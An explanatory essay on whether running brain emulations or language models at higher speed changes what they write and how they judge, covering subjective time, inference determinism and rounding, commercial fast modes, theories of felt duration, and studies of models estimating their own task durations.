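# Would running an AI at high speed change what it writes and how it judges?

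## What it means to run a mind faster

A digital mind is a system that does a mind's work on a computer, whether or not it is conscious. Human brains all work at roughly the same pace, but whoever runs a digital mind can move it to faster hardware and get the same work in less time. Most writing on sped-up minds is about how much they could accomplish. A narrower question is whether speed would change the work itself. Would a novel that such a mind finished in a few hours differ from the one it would have written over a year? Would its judgement be better or worse, and would several copies of one writer agree about what to write?

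### Emulations and language models

Most thought experiments about fast minds concern emulations, which are digital minds made by copying the structure of a particular human brain into software. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe one way to do this in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them finely enough to record the neurons and their connections. They combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and run the result on a computer. If the procedure works, the program has roughly the original person's memories, personality and habits of thought, and it can live in a virtual reality or control a robot body. The technology is hypothetical, and philosophers dispute whether the program would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and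 Society* (2023), that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, works out what a society of emulations might look like. He calls an emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed a "kilo-em" and one that runs at a thousandth of human speed a "milli-em". He expects the kilo-em's speed to be typical.

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage one token at a time. A token is about a word or less. Today's AI writers are built on such models.

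Counting steps is useful for both kinds of mind. A step is one update of the mind's state. A language model takes one step for every token it produces. An emulation takes one step each time the computer works out what all the neurons do next.

### Clock time and subjective time

Clock time is time as people and instruments outside the mind measure it. Subjective time is the amount of mental life lived through. The speed-up factor, k, is the number of times faster a mind runs than a reference mind, usually a human one. For an emulation,

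subjective time = k × clock time.

At k = 1000, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, one second on the wall clock is 17 minutes for the emulation.

The equation assumes that the amount of experience depends on the computation performed, not on how long it takes. Bostrom and Shulman state that a computer running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. They count copies separately from duration, so two emulations that each live a year add up to two one-year lives rather than one two-year life. Someone who doubts that software can be conscious can still use k, because it also measures how much thinking, or whatever the program does instead, fits into an hour.

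Subjective time is different from felt duration, which is how long an experience seems to whoever has it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the ordinary example of a person who believes it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. Felt duration has its own theories and can differ from both clock time and the number of steps.

For language models, it is safer to count steps than subjective time, because present systems may not have any mental life to measure. Clock time is the number of steps divided by the number of steps per second, and companies already sell faster speeds separately from the model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard tier, at up to 750 tokens per second. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* describes the tier as a new way of serving an existing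 model. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has a Fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token. In both cases the reference mind is the same model at its usual speed, so k is at most 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.5 for Claude Fable 5.2.

A book written in Anthropic's Fast mode costs twice as much as one written at standard speed. Hanson assumes different pricing for emulations. He expects the cost of running one to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. An emulation at double speed would then cost twice as much per hour but need half the hours, so a book would cost the same at either speed.

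### Two readings of "a short subjective time"

An emulated writer who needs one year of subjective time per novel would take ten years to finish a ten-novel series at human speed. At k = 1000, the series would take 3,650 ÷ 1,000 = 3.65 days, or a little under nine hours per novel.

This emulation spent ten subjective years writing the series. It lived through every hour of the work, including the false starts and the chapters it threw away, while people outside saw it finish within four days.

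The phrase does fit a different writer, one that needs few steps per page, perhaps because it plans less, revises less, or gets its sentences right the first time. If it needs a tenth of the steps, it spends one subjective year on the whole series, no matter how fast it runs.

| Writer | k | Subjective time for ten novels | Clock time for ten novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the steps, human speed | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
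| All the steps, fast | 1,000 | 10 years | 3.65 days |
| A tenth of the steps, human speed | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| A tenth of the steps, fast | 1,000 | 1 year | 8.8 hours |

The delivery date alone is not enough to tell which kind of writer produced a series. A series that arrives after 3.65 days could come from an emulation at k = 1000 that took all the steps, or from one at k = 100 that took a tenth of them.

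This matters because our intuitions about haste come from human beings, who cannot change their k. A human novelist who finishes a book in nine hours has left out nearly everything that novelists do in a year. The suspicion that quick work is shallow is therefore about missing steps, and it applies to the writer that needs few steps per page but not to the emulation that put in its full year. The opposite worry, that ten years on one series would bore a writer or change its character, applies to the emulation that spent ten years and much less to a writer that spent one year. The question of how long the work feels likewise applies to a mind that lives through it. The problem of waiting for slow readers depends on k and can affect either writer.

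Stimulant drugs can make a person's thoughts race, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that they much change the speed of the brain's basic computations. They suggest that the person more likely flits between more thoughts and gives less subjective time to each. If so, the person resembles the writer with few steps per page, though the change may feel like a speed-up.

A language model that writes straight through, without planning or revising, takes close to the minimum number of steps. Suppose a 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens. At 750 tokens per second, the model writes it in just under three minutes, and ten such novels in half an hour. At a fourteenth of that speed, the ten take nearly seven hours. Comparing either time with a human author's ten years would mix up two differences, because the model produces tokens quickly and also produces very few of them per finished page. A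 model that wrote nine tokens of notes and drafts for every token it kept would take ten times as long at the same speed.

The same ambiguity would arise in law. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation sentenced to four years in prison. At k = 1000, the prisoner would experience four years of clock time as 4,000 years, whereas four subjective years would pass in a day and a half. They propose, without arguing for it, that subjective duration is what counts wherever the length of an experience matters morally. A publisher's deadline, however, is set in clock time.

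### Bostrom's illustrations

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known descriptions of a very fast mind. Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but faster by several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

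The arithmetic mostly holds. At k = 10,000, four hours become 40,000 hours, or a little over four and a half years, a normal length for a doctorate. Three to five seconds at the same speed become eight to fourteen hours of reading. At k = 1,000,000, a year of about 31.6 million seconds passes in 31.6 seconds, and a thousand years pass in just under 8.8 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky round these figures to 31 seconds and eight and a half hours.

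One of the book's examples overstates how long a fall would seem to last. Bostrom describes a mind at k = 10,000 watching a teacup dropped by a friend sink towards the carpet for several hours. A cup that falls one metre lands after about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter of subjective time. To fall for three subjective hours, it would have to start from about the height of a second-floor window. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it suggests that people have poor intuitions about factors of this size.

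All these examples concern the emulation that goes through every step. The thesis takes an afternoon of our time, but the emulation spends more than four years working on it. The thesis also has to require little from the outside world, because a half-hour meeting with a human supervisor would last nearly seven months for the emulation, and a laboratory experiment could take lifetimes.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues from existing hardware that such speeds are physically possible. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while the supplement puts the fastest neurons at about a hundred firings per second. Even if the work of one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine would be 10,000 times faster. Only operations done in a row limit speed, because operations done side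 by side need more transistors but no more time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky put the fastest neurons at 1,000 firings per second. At a billion switches per second and a thousand operations per firing, the machine would then be 1,000 times faster, which is still enough for the ten novels in 3.65 days.

The supplement uses this to show only that the speed of the parts does not rule out a fast mind. It does not show that anyone could build one, and it does not offer this as an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron requires. Speed also does not give a mind abilities it lacked when slow. The writer Vernor Vinge made this point by asking what a dog's mind would gain from running very fast.

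### Five things that "faster" can bring with it

When people imagine a faster writer they tend to change several things at once. For the ten novels at k = 1000, "faster" can bring:

1. The same steps sooner. The emulation writes the series it would have written anyway and delivers it after 3.65 days instead of ten years.
2. More steps by the same deadline. If the publisher is content to wait the ten years, the emulation can spend 1,000 subjective years on each novel.
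3. Slower feedback per step. A reader who needs a week for the first novel responds after 19 subjective years, when the series is already complete.
4. A longer life per clock day. An instance, meaning one running copy of a mind, lives 2.7 years every day. Drift, the gradual change in its values, character or style as it keeps running, has that much longer to work.
5. More divergence between copies per clock day. Someone can fork the writer, making two or more instances from one state. Hanson describes such copies as starting with exactly the same memories and mental habits and having different experiences from then on. After one clock day each has 2.7 years behind it that the other did not share.

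Only the early delivery follows from speed alone. The other effects also require that someone keeps the old deadline, that the readers stay slow, that the same instance goes on running, or that someone makes copies. Sandberg (2018) discusses some of the same effects in his account of the value of speed-ups, which includes higher productivity, earlier results and shifts in feedback. He adds that fast decisions are not necessarily better, since they may rest on little data. A mind can take a very large number of steps between one piece of feedback and the next, and those steps supply no new data from outside.

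Whether feedback seems slow depends on who is waiting for it. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. With the faster service, OpenAI expects them to fit several rounds into one working day, so their feedback comes sooner. The model takes no steps between their requests, so it doesn't experience a long wait. An emulation that someone leaves running would experience one. It could pause or slow down until the readers catch up, but then the series would take longer by the clock.

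Distance has a similar effect. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. At that distance, a signal travelling at the speed of light takes a tenth of a millisecond to go there and back, which is a tenth of a second to them.

Running more copies of a mind is different from running one copy faster, though both produce more pages per day. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. For novels, how much the difference matters depends on how closely the books are connected. Ten forks at k = 1000 could write one novel each and finish all ten in under nine hours, but the fork writing the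 seventh book in a series would not have read the sixth.

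## Why clock speed alone leaves the text unchanged

An AI that takes the same steps on faster hardware produces the same text, because each step's result depends on its inputs, which don't include how long the computer takes. Companies now sell the same language model at two speeds, which is close to a real example. They also sell faster services that change the model as well as the speed.

### The argument

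Let s(n) be the state of a mind after n steps. Let x(n) be whatever reaches it from outside at that point, and r(n) any random number that the step uses. A fixed rule f gives the next state:

s(n+1) = f(s(n), x(n), r(n)).

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and x(n) is anything a user or another program adds. Under the rule f, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. For an emulation, the state is the condition of every simulated neuron and connection, x(n) is the input to its senses, and r(n) is any noise in the simulation.

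Suppose someone runs the same mind twice, at different speeds, from the same starting state s(0). If x(0) and r(0) are also the same, both runs reach the same s(1). If x(1) and r(1) are the same, both reach the same s(2), and so on to the last page. The clock time for the whole book is the sum of the steps' durations, but the rule that produces each state doesn't include those durations. Changing them therefore changes when the book is finished, but not the states.

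Suppose a model writes a 4,000-token chapter beginning "The ferry was" twice, once at 50 tokens per second, which takes 80 seconds, and once at 500, which takes eight. In both runs, the model gives "late" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, "empty" 0.3 and "gone" 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "late" if it is below 0.5, "empty" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "gone" if it is higher. Both runs use the same list of random numbers, and the first number is 0.62, so the next word in both is "empty". The model then calculates the same probabilities for the word after "The ferry was empty", and the software uses the same second number. If the operator of the slow run stopped the machine overnight after the word "was", the next word would still be "empty".

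In ordinary use, each run gets fresh random numbers, so the two chapters will differ, but they would differ just as much if both ran at the same speed. The probability of any particular chapter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. None of these probabilities depends on how long the computation takes, so speed alone doesn't change the probability of a good chapter.

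Running a brain emulation faster doesn't change the relative timing of its signals, because the emulation counts milliseconds in simulated time. Timing matters in a brain because two signals that reach a neuron within a few milliseconds of each other may make it fire, when the same signals further apart would not. If each step of the emulation advances every neuron by a tenth of a simulated millisecond, then at k = 1000 the computer completes the step in a ten-thousandth of a real millisecond, but the two signals are still the same number of steps apart. A drug that sped up only some of a brain's processes would be different, because it would change f.

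*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal definition and a computer-checked proof for language models. The definition compares two requests to the same model on the same kind of system, with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws. It keeps only each request's own outputs, in order, and ignores their timing. The system counts as deterministic if the shorter record always matches the beginning of the longer one, bit for bit. A run that stalls for hours still satisfies the definition, because its output so far matches the beginning of the other run's output.

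Qin and colleagues then built a server program, also called Vosti, and proved that it meets the definition. The central step of the proof is that the model's scores for the next token depend only on the tokens before it, however the server schedules its work. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched exactly. The proof assumes fixed hardware, so it covers a server that speeds up because fewer people are using it, but not a move to a different chip.

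### Hutter's sped-up society

The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, applies similar reasoning to a whole society. He imagines speeding up the computers that run a virtual world of simulated humans. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up at the same rate, nothing changes for them, and they have no way to notice. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down, and the people in it seem slower but no less intelligent.

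People outside, by contrast, first see the society speed up. For a while they can record its affairs and replay them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later their recording equipment cannot keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter suggests that the society might eventually look like noise to them. He concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, since the insiders may notice nothing and the outsiders may be unable to follow.

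His case for the noise depends partly on compression rather than speed. He expects an advanced society to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't unpack it. If a society at k = 1000 kept sending out ordinary novels, outsiders could read any one of them at their own pace, although they could never read them all.

### The same model at two speeds

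Anthropic has sold a fast mode for some of its Claude models since February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported at launch that the mode ran Claude Opus 4.6 up to 2.5 times faster for up to six times the price. The price has since fallen to twice the standard rate.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes the service as the same model with "a faster inference configuration" and no change to intelligence or capabilities. Inference means running a trained model to produce text. Fast mode produces more tokens per second once the model starts writing, but it may not shorten the wait for the first token. In its guide to the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic also separates fast mode from the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. A customer can choose fast mode with high effort or standard speed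 with low effort.

In terms of the formula, Anthropic claims that f stays the same and the steps take less time. Anthropic sells fast mode, and outside testers do not appear to have published a comparison of its quality with that of the normal mode. In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, the software engineer Goedecke put Opus 4.6 at about 65 tokens per second normally and 170 in fast mode. He accepted that customers get the real Opus 4.6 in both cases.

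Anthropic has not explained how the mode works. Goedecke guesses that the servers process customers' requests in smaller batches, which makes each request faster and more expensive. One of his readers suggested instead that the mode uses more aggressive speculative decoding, in which a process that needs little compute proposes several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. Either technique could change individual words without affecting the quality of the writing, because both can change how the computer rounds numbers.

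### Faster services that change the writer

OpenAI took a different route to speed in the same month. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on specialized Cerebras chips. Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so it computes a different function f. OpenAI also tuned it to make minimal edits and to run tests only when the user asks.

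How much accuracy Spark lost depended on the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it reached similar accuracy to the full model in two to three minutes instead of 15 to 17, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another programming test, it scored 58.4% against the full model's 77.3%. Goedecke tried Spark and disliked it because it got confused and misused its tools in ways the full model would not. He argued that users of coding agents spend more time handling mistakes than waiting.

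A provider can also keep the model and make its arithmetic less exact. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable next tokens, assuming that any errors would affect only very improbable ones. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that a bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and that the most probable token could be dropped altogether. Anthropic had encountered a related bug in December 2024, when parts of the system worked at different levels of precision and ranked different tokens first. The patch for that bug hid the later one until engineers removed the patch in August 2025.

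Anthropic then switched to the exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency. These were bugs, and the company states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Still, its evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A shortcut can therefore make a model's writing slightly worse for weeks before anyone can show it.

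The most direct way to get an answer sooner is to have the model reason less. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The model and its speed per token had stayed the same, but it was taking fewer steps, like the writer in the earlier table that needs a tenth as many.

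A second change that spring was also meant to save time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once so that the session would resume faster. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug left the rule f intact but removed part of the state s(n). A novelist who lost all planning notes after every chapter would have a similar problem at any writing speed.

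### Rounding and the other people on the server

A language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even with no deliberate randomness, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

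A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token, in an order that depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest programs split the sums among the parts of the chip differently depending on the batch's size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason why commercial models give varying answers. The lab points out that the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, contrary to a previously common explanation that answers vary because the parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also give the same results, but no single user controls what the others send.

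The lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was zero, so the software always picked the most probable token. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

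The researchers then replaced the arithmetic programs with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence for the invariance argument, because the variation vanished once f no longer depended on the other users. The deterministic software was slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved deterministic version.

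Rounding usually changes a word only when two candidates are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same question assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once a word differs, the two runs continue from different text, and later differences can grow.

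Yuan and colleagues ran four models on two types of graphics chip, with two chip counts and three batch sizes, always picking the most probable token. When one small reasoning model used common 16-bit numbers, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, both variations disappeared on that test. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point even with 16-bit numbers. Much of the nine-point variation was therefore probably luck on a short test, rather than some set-ups being better than others.

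Two runs of a novel would almost never match under these conditions. The Feynman texts had split into 80 versions within 1,000 tokens, and a 130,000-token novel contains many more near-ties between words. An early switch between two equally good words might eventually lead to a different plot. But two runs at the same speed would also split. To find out whether fast mode changes the writing, a tester would need to generate many texts in each mode and check whether the two groups differ more than two groups of standard-speed texts do.

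Removing the variation completely takes more than fixing the batch size. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two widely used server programs. With Gemma3-4B, every mode they tried still produced some mismatched scores, for instance when the server processed a passage all at once instead of token by token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that batch-invariant programs can still give different results on different types of chip, so moving an AI to newer hardware to speed it up could change what it writes. The same paper presents a method that gives identical results across chip types by using only arithmetic operations that follow a common standard.

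Most providers have little reason to guarantee exactly repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in one existing system, a single request for exact repeatability forced the whole batch onto slower programs and cut the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic runs for debugging and verification.

### Equal inputs at every step

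The argument also holds only if x(n) is the same at every step of both runs. Giving a model a complete prompt and waiting for the chapter meets this condition, because nothing else reaches the model until it stops.

Speed can change the text when an editor comments during the writing. Suppose the editor reads the opening pages of a 130,000-token novel and sends a note after ten minutes. At 54 tokens per second, the model has written about 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the book, when the note arrives. At 750 tokens per second, it finished the book seven minutes earlier. Only the slower run has the note while writing the last three quarters, so the two books can differ even if the model, the random numbers and the rounding are identical. A model that can see a clock also gets different inputs at the two speeds.

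According to Hutter, if an agent and its environment speed up together, their interaction stays the same. If only the agent speeds up, it receives less information per unit of its own thinking but can reflect more on what it receives. He expects its decisions to improve, perhaps only up to a limit set by the available information. For example, an emulation at k = 1000 would get each of its editor's notes at the same step as before if the editor also ran at k = 1000, but many steps later if the editor were a human, who cannot speed up.

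## How long the writing feels to the writer

In the 1860s, the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer asked how nature would look to people whose lives ran a thousand times faster than ours. Someone who would have lived for 80 years would live for 29 days. Von Baer stipulated that this person would lose none of his inner life. His pulse would beat a thousand times faster, and he would take in as many sights and sounds between two beats as we do, so the 29 days would feel to him like a whole lifetime.

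He could follow a flying bullet with his eyes. If his life began at new moon, he would see the moon grow and shrink once, and in old age he would conclude that the nights would stay dark. He could know of winter only from the writings of earlier generations, which von Baer thought he might well doubt. At a million times human speed, life would last about 40 minutes, and a philosopher born on a summer evening would watch the sun sink and predict the end of the world. Von Baer also imagined people a thousand times slower than us. A year would seem to them to last less than nine hours, and they would see the grass grow.

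The month-long life runs at the same speed as the emulation that writes ten novels in 3.65 days. That emulation would live through ten subjective years of writing. If it watched a real street while it worked, it would see three or four sunrises, 2.7 subjective years apart. In a virtual house that ran as fast as it did, it would see 3,650 sunrises. The real street would give it much less to describe.

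Von Baer thought that slower observers would understand nature better, because they would see constant change where faster ones see fixed objects. His fast observers go wrong because they die within a month, before they have seen a second lunar cycle. An emulation of a forty-year-old novelist remembers forty years of seasons and need not stop after a month, so von Baer's argument does not suggest that speed would make its judgement worse.

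### Two theories of felt duration

People can misjudge how much time has passed without feeling it pass any differently. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen therefore distinguishes felt duration from judged duration, which is only a belief, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. In experiments Mogensen cites, people's reports that time was flying or dragging were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound had lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute. A 2023 version of the paper also reports that people with depression tend to feel time passing slowly, but their estimates of durations do not differ significantly from other people's.

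An emulation that has always run at k = 1000 has no slower life to compare with its own, so it normally wouldn't feel that time was passing quickly or slowly. Mogensen asks what changes in a person when time seems to drag, and then whether some minds always have more of it.

One answer is that people notice how quickly outside events unfold compared with their own thoughts. Mogensen calls this the cognitivist theory and takes it from the philosophers Arstila and Phillips. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On this theory, danger sped up the student's thinking, so the student had more thoughts than usual before the car stopped. The theory doesn't require perception to speed up too, and researchers who tested people during frightening free falls found no evidence that they could see faster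 changes than usual.

On the cognitivist view, how long the ten novels feel to write depends on which clock the emulation compares its thoughts with. It does a thousand times the usual amount of thinking between two ticks of a real clock, so the outside world seems to crawl. But it does the normal amount between ticks of a clock in its virtual study, and the series feels like ten ordinary years of work. The theory is harder to apply to a mind unlike ours, because nobody has a unit for amounts of thought. Mogensen likens the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

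The other theory holds that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it fills. In an early version, von Baer took the basic unit to be the time a person needs to become aware of a sense impression, which he put at between a sixth and a tenth of a second. The philosopher Merino-Rajme defends a modern version. Some of the evidence comes from spinning wheels, which can seem to turn backwards even in steady light, as they do in films. In one experiment, people watched a stream of lines that shifted briefly one way and then the other, and the two shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when a third shift came only 160 milliseconds after the second, the second and third shifts did not cancel out, which suggests that the brain had closed one frame and started the next. Not all researchers find such evidence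 persuasive.

If each frame takes 450 milliseconds, a person awake for 16 hours a day has 128,000 frames a day and about 467 million in ten years. The emulation has the same 467 million frames in its 3.65 days, each lasting less than half a millisecond. A writer that needed a tenth as many steps would have about 47 million frames, and its series would feel like one year.

The theories differ if thought and perception change speed separately. If engineers made an emulation's thoughts run ten times faster while its senses kept their old pace, time would seem to it to slow down according to the cognitivist theory but not the frame theory. When the whole emulation speeds up together with its virtual study, the series feels like ten years under both theories.

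### The same computation at another clock speed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that subjective duration is what counts morally, and they call this the principle of the subjective rate of time. On this principle, an emulation that found writing its seventh novel tedious from beginning to end suffered a year of tedium, even though the novel took less than nine hours by the clock.

Mogensen accepts that felt duration may vary between minds, but he denies that it makes an experience better or worse. On the cognitivist theory, a pain feels longer when faster thoughts accompany it, and he sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make the pain worse. On the frame theory, extra frames might matter if people were briefly unconscious between frames and a faster mind had shorter gaps. But if a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap y, closing every gap multiplies the time spent in pain by only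 1 + y/x. If frames and gaps were equally long, 3.65 days of tedium could be at most twice as bad for the emulation as for a human, which is far less bad than ten years of it.

Many people nevertheless find the principle convincing when they think about simulations. Mogensen describes a woman called Simone, whose nervous system is recorded by tiny probes from birth. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but the computer performs the same computations in each. It seems natural to say that all these lives feel the same and are equally pleasant to live. Mogensen considers two arguments for this view.

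The argument from indistinguishability is that no simulated Simone could tell from her own experience which run she was in. But comparing two experiences requires deciding which moments in them correspond. If we pair the moments by the clock, the runs are easy to tell apart, because after 30 minutes one Simone may be middle-aged and another newly born. If we pair them by subjective time, we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure. The remaining option is to accept any pairing in which every moment matches its partner.

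Mogensen replies to that option with a small mathematical example. One mind feels a constant pain for one second and has almost no memory. Another feels the same pain for two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t pairs each moment t of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, so the half-second mark goes with the one-second mark and the two endings go together. Every pair matches, because all the moments are alike. Yet the longer pain seems worse, since it lasts twice as long and is otherwise the same. So a perfect pairing is not enough to make two experiences equally bad.

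The argument from computational equivalence does not depend on a pairing. Like the rule f, an abstract description of a computation leaves out how long each step takes, so if a mind is such a computation, the machine's speed makes no difference to it. Mogensen answers that omitting time is a well-known weakness of such descriptions. Because thinking and conscious experience happen in real time, we should presume that a description without time is incomplete.

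A defender of computational equivalence can accept the example of the two pains, because it doesn't specify how a computer produces the longer pain. If the computer simulates two seconds of pain, it performs more computation, and both sides can agree that the result is worse. If it simulates one second at half speed, it performs the same computation as for the shorter pain, and the defender will deny that the longer pain is worse.

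The defender can also agree that time belongs in a full account of the mind. Mogensen notes that defenders of computational theories already add assumptions about how long each operation takes in the brain. Those assumptions help explain how quickly people react and which signals reach a neuron together. But an emulation keeps the relative timing of its signals at any speed, so the assumptions do not show that clock time determines how much the emulation experiences.

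The view that clock time matters also has a strange consequence. An operator could halve an emulation's speed by leaving the computer idle after every step. If the emulation feels nothing while the computer is idle, the slower run contains no extra experience. But on this view, the operator could double the experience by making each step take twice as long instead.

These answers make computational equivalence the more plausible view, but nobody could confirm it by asking the emulation. Given the same inputs, the fast and the slow emulation would both write in their diaries that the seventh novel had dragged on for a year. Even if one experienced more than the other, it could not report the difference, and the novels would be identical. Boredom or impatience could affect the writing, but they would arise at the same page in both runs.

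### How well language models judge their own pace

Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything while it writes, but researchers can ask it how long a task will take and compare its estimate with the actual time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models this way on 68 short tasks, including coding, summarizing and creative writing. The median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times for its older GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the true duration. Garikaparthi's headline claim that models overestimate by four to seven times therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models.

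The models were not much better at picking which of two tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. For example, a coding problem labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right, which suggests that it relied on how hard the tasks looked, although 11 pairs is a small sample.

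Asking for the estimate after the task did not make it much more accurate. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken eight seconds. It underestimated longer tasks with several stages, estimating 30 seconds for runs that had taken ten minutes.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have learned from text how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer. A model's estimate of the time is part of its output, so by the argument about clock speed it will be the same on either machine unless the model receives a clock reading. A model that guessed correctly at standard speed would therefore be wrong in fast mode.

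Models can use the length of a text to estimate roughly how long it took to write. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to write. When told only that the same model had written both answers at a constant speed, the models chose the longer one in 67% to 92% of cases. The researchers then added false timestamps that gave the longer answer the shorter writing time. Two reasoning models followed the timestamps at least 98% of the time, but one small model did so only 27% of the time.

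The largest test of this kind, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), covers much longer work. Its 222 tasks range from exam questions to research projects that can take many hours. It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as agents, meaning that the models could run programs and use other tools. Each model forecast how long it would need for a task and then did the task in a separate run without a time limit.

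Most forecasts were too long. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, while the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. On average, Sol's forecasts were about three times as long as its runs. If a faster service cut every run to a fourteenth of its length, the same forecasts would be about 42 times as long as the runs.

The researchers also asked the models how long 23 finished tasks had taken. When Sol could see the full record of the session, its typical error was 7%, because the record contains many timestamps and notes on how long each program ran. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of more than five. Most of that error came from exam questions, which the models answer mainly by thinking. Without those questions, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.7.

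In a further experiment, the researchers asked each model to work on a task for a set length of time, with three different lengths per task. The models could check a clock.

| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error of forecasts | Typical error afterwards, without time cues | Runs within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 2.6 times | 4% |
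| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 5.4 times | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 2.6 times | 63% |

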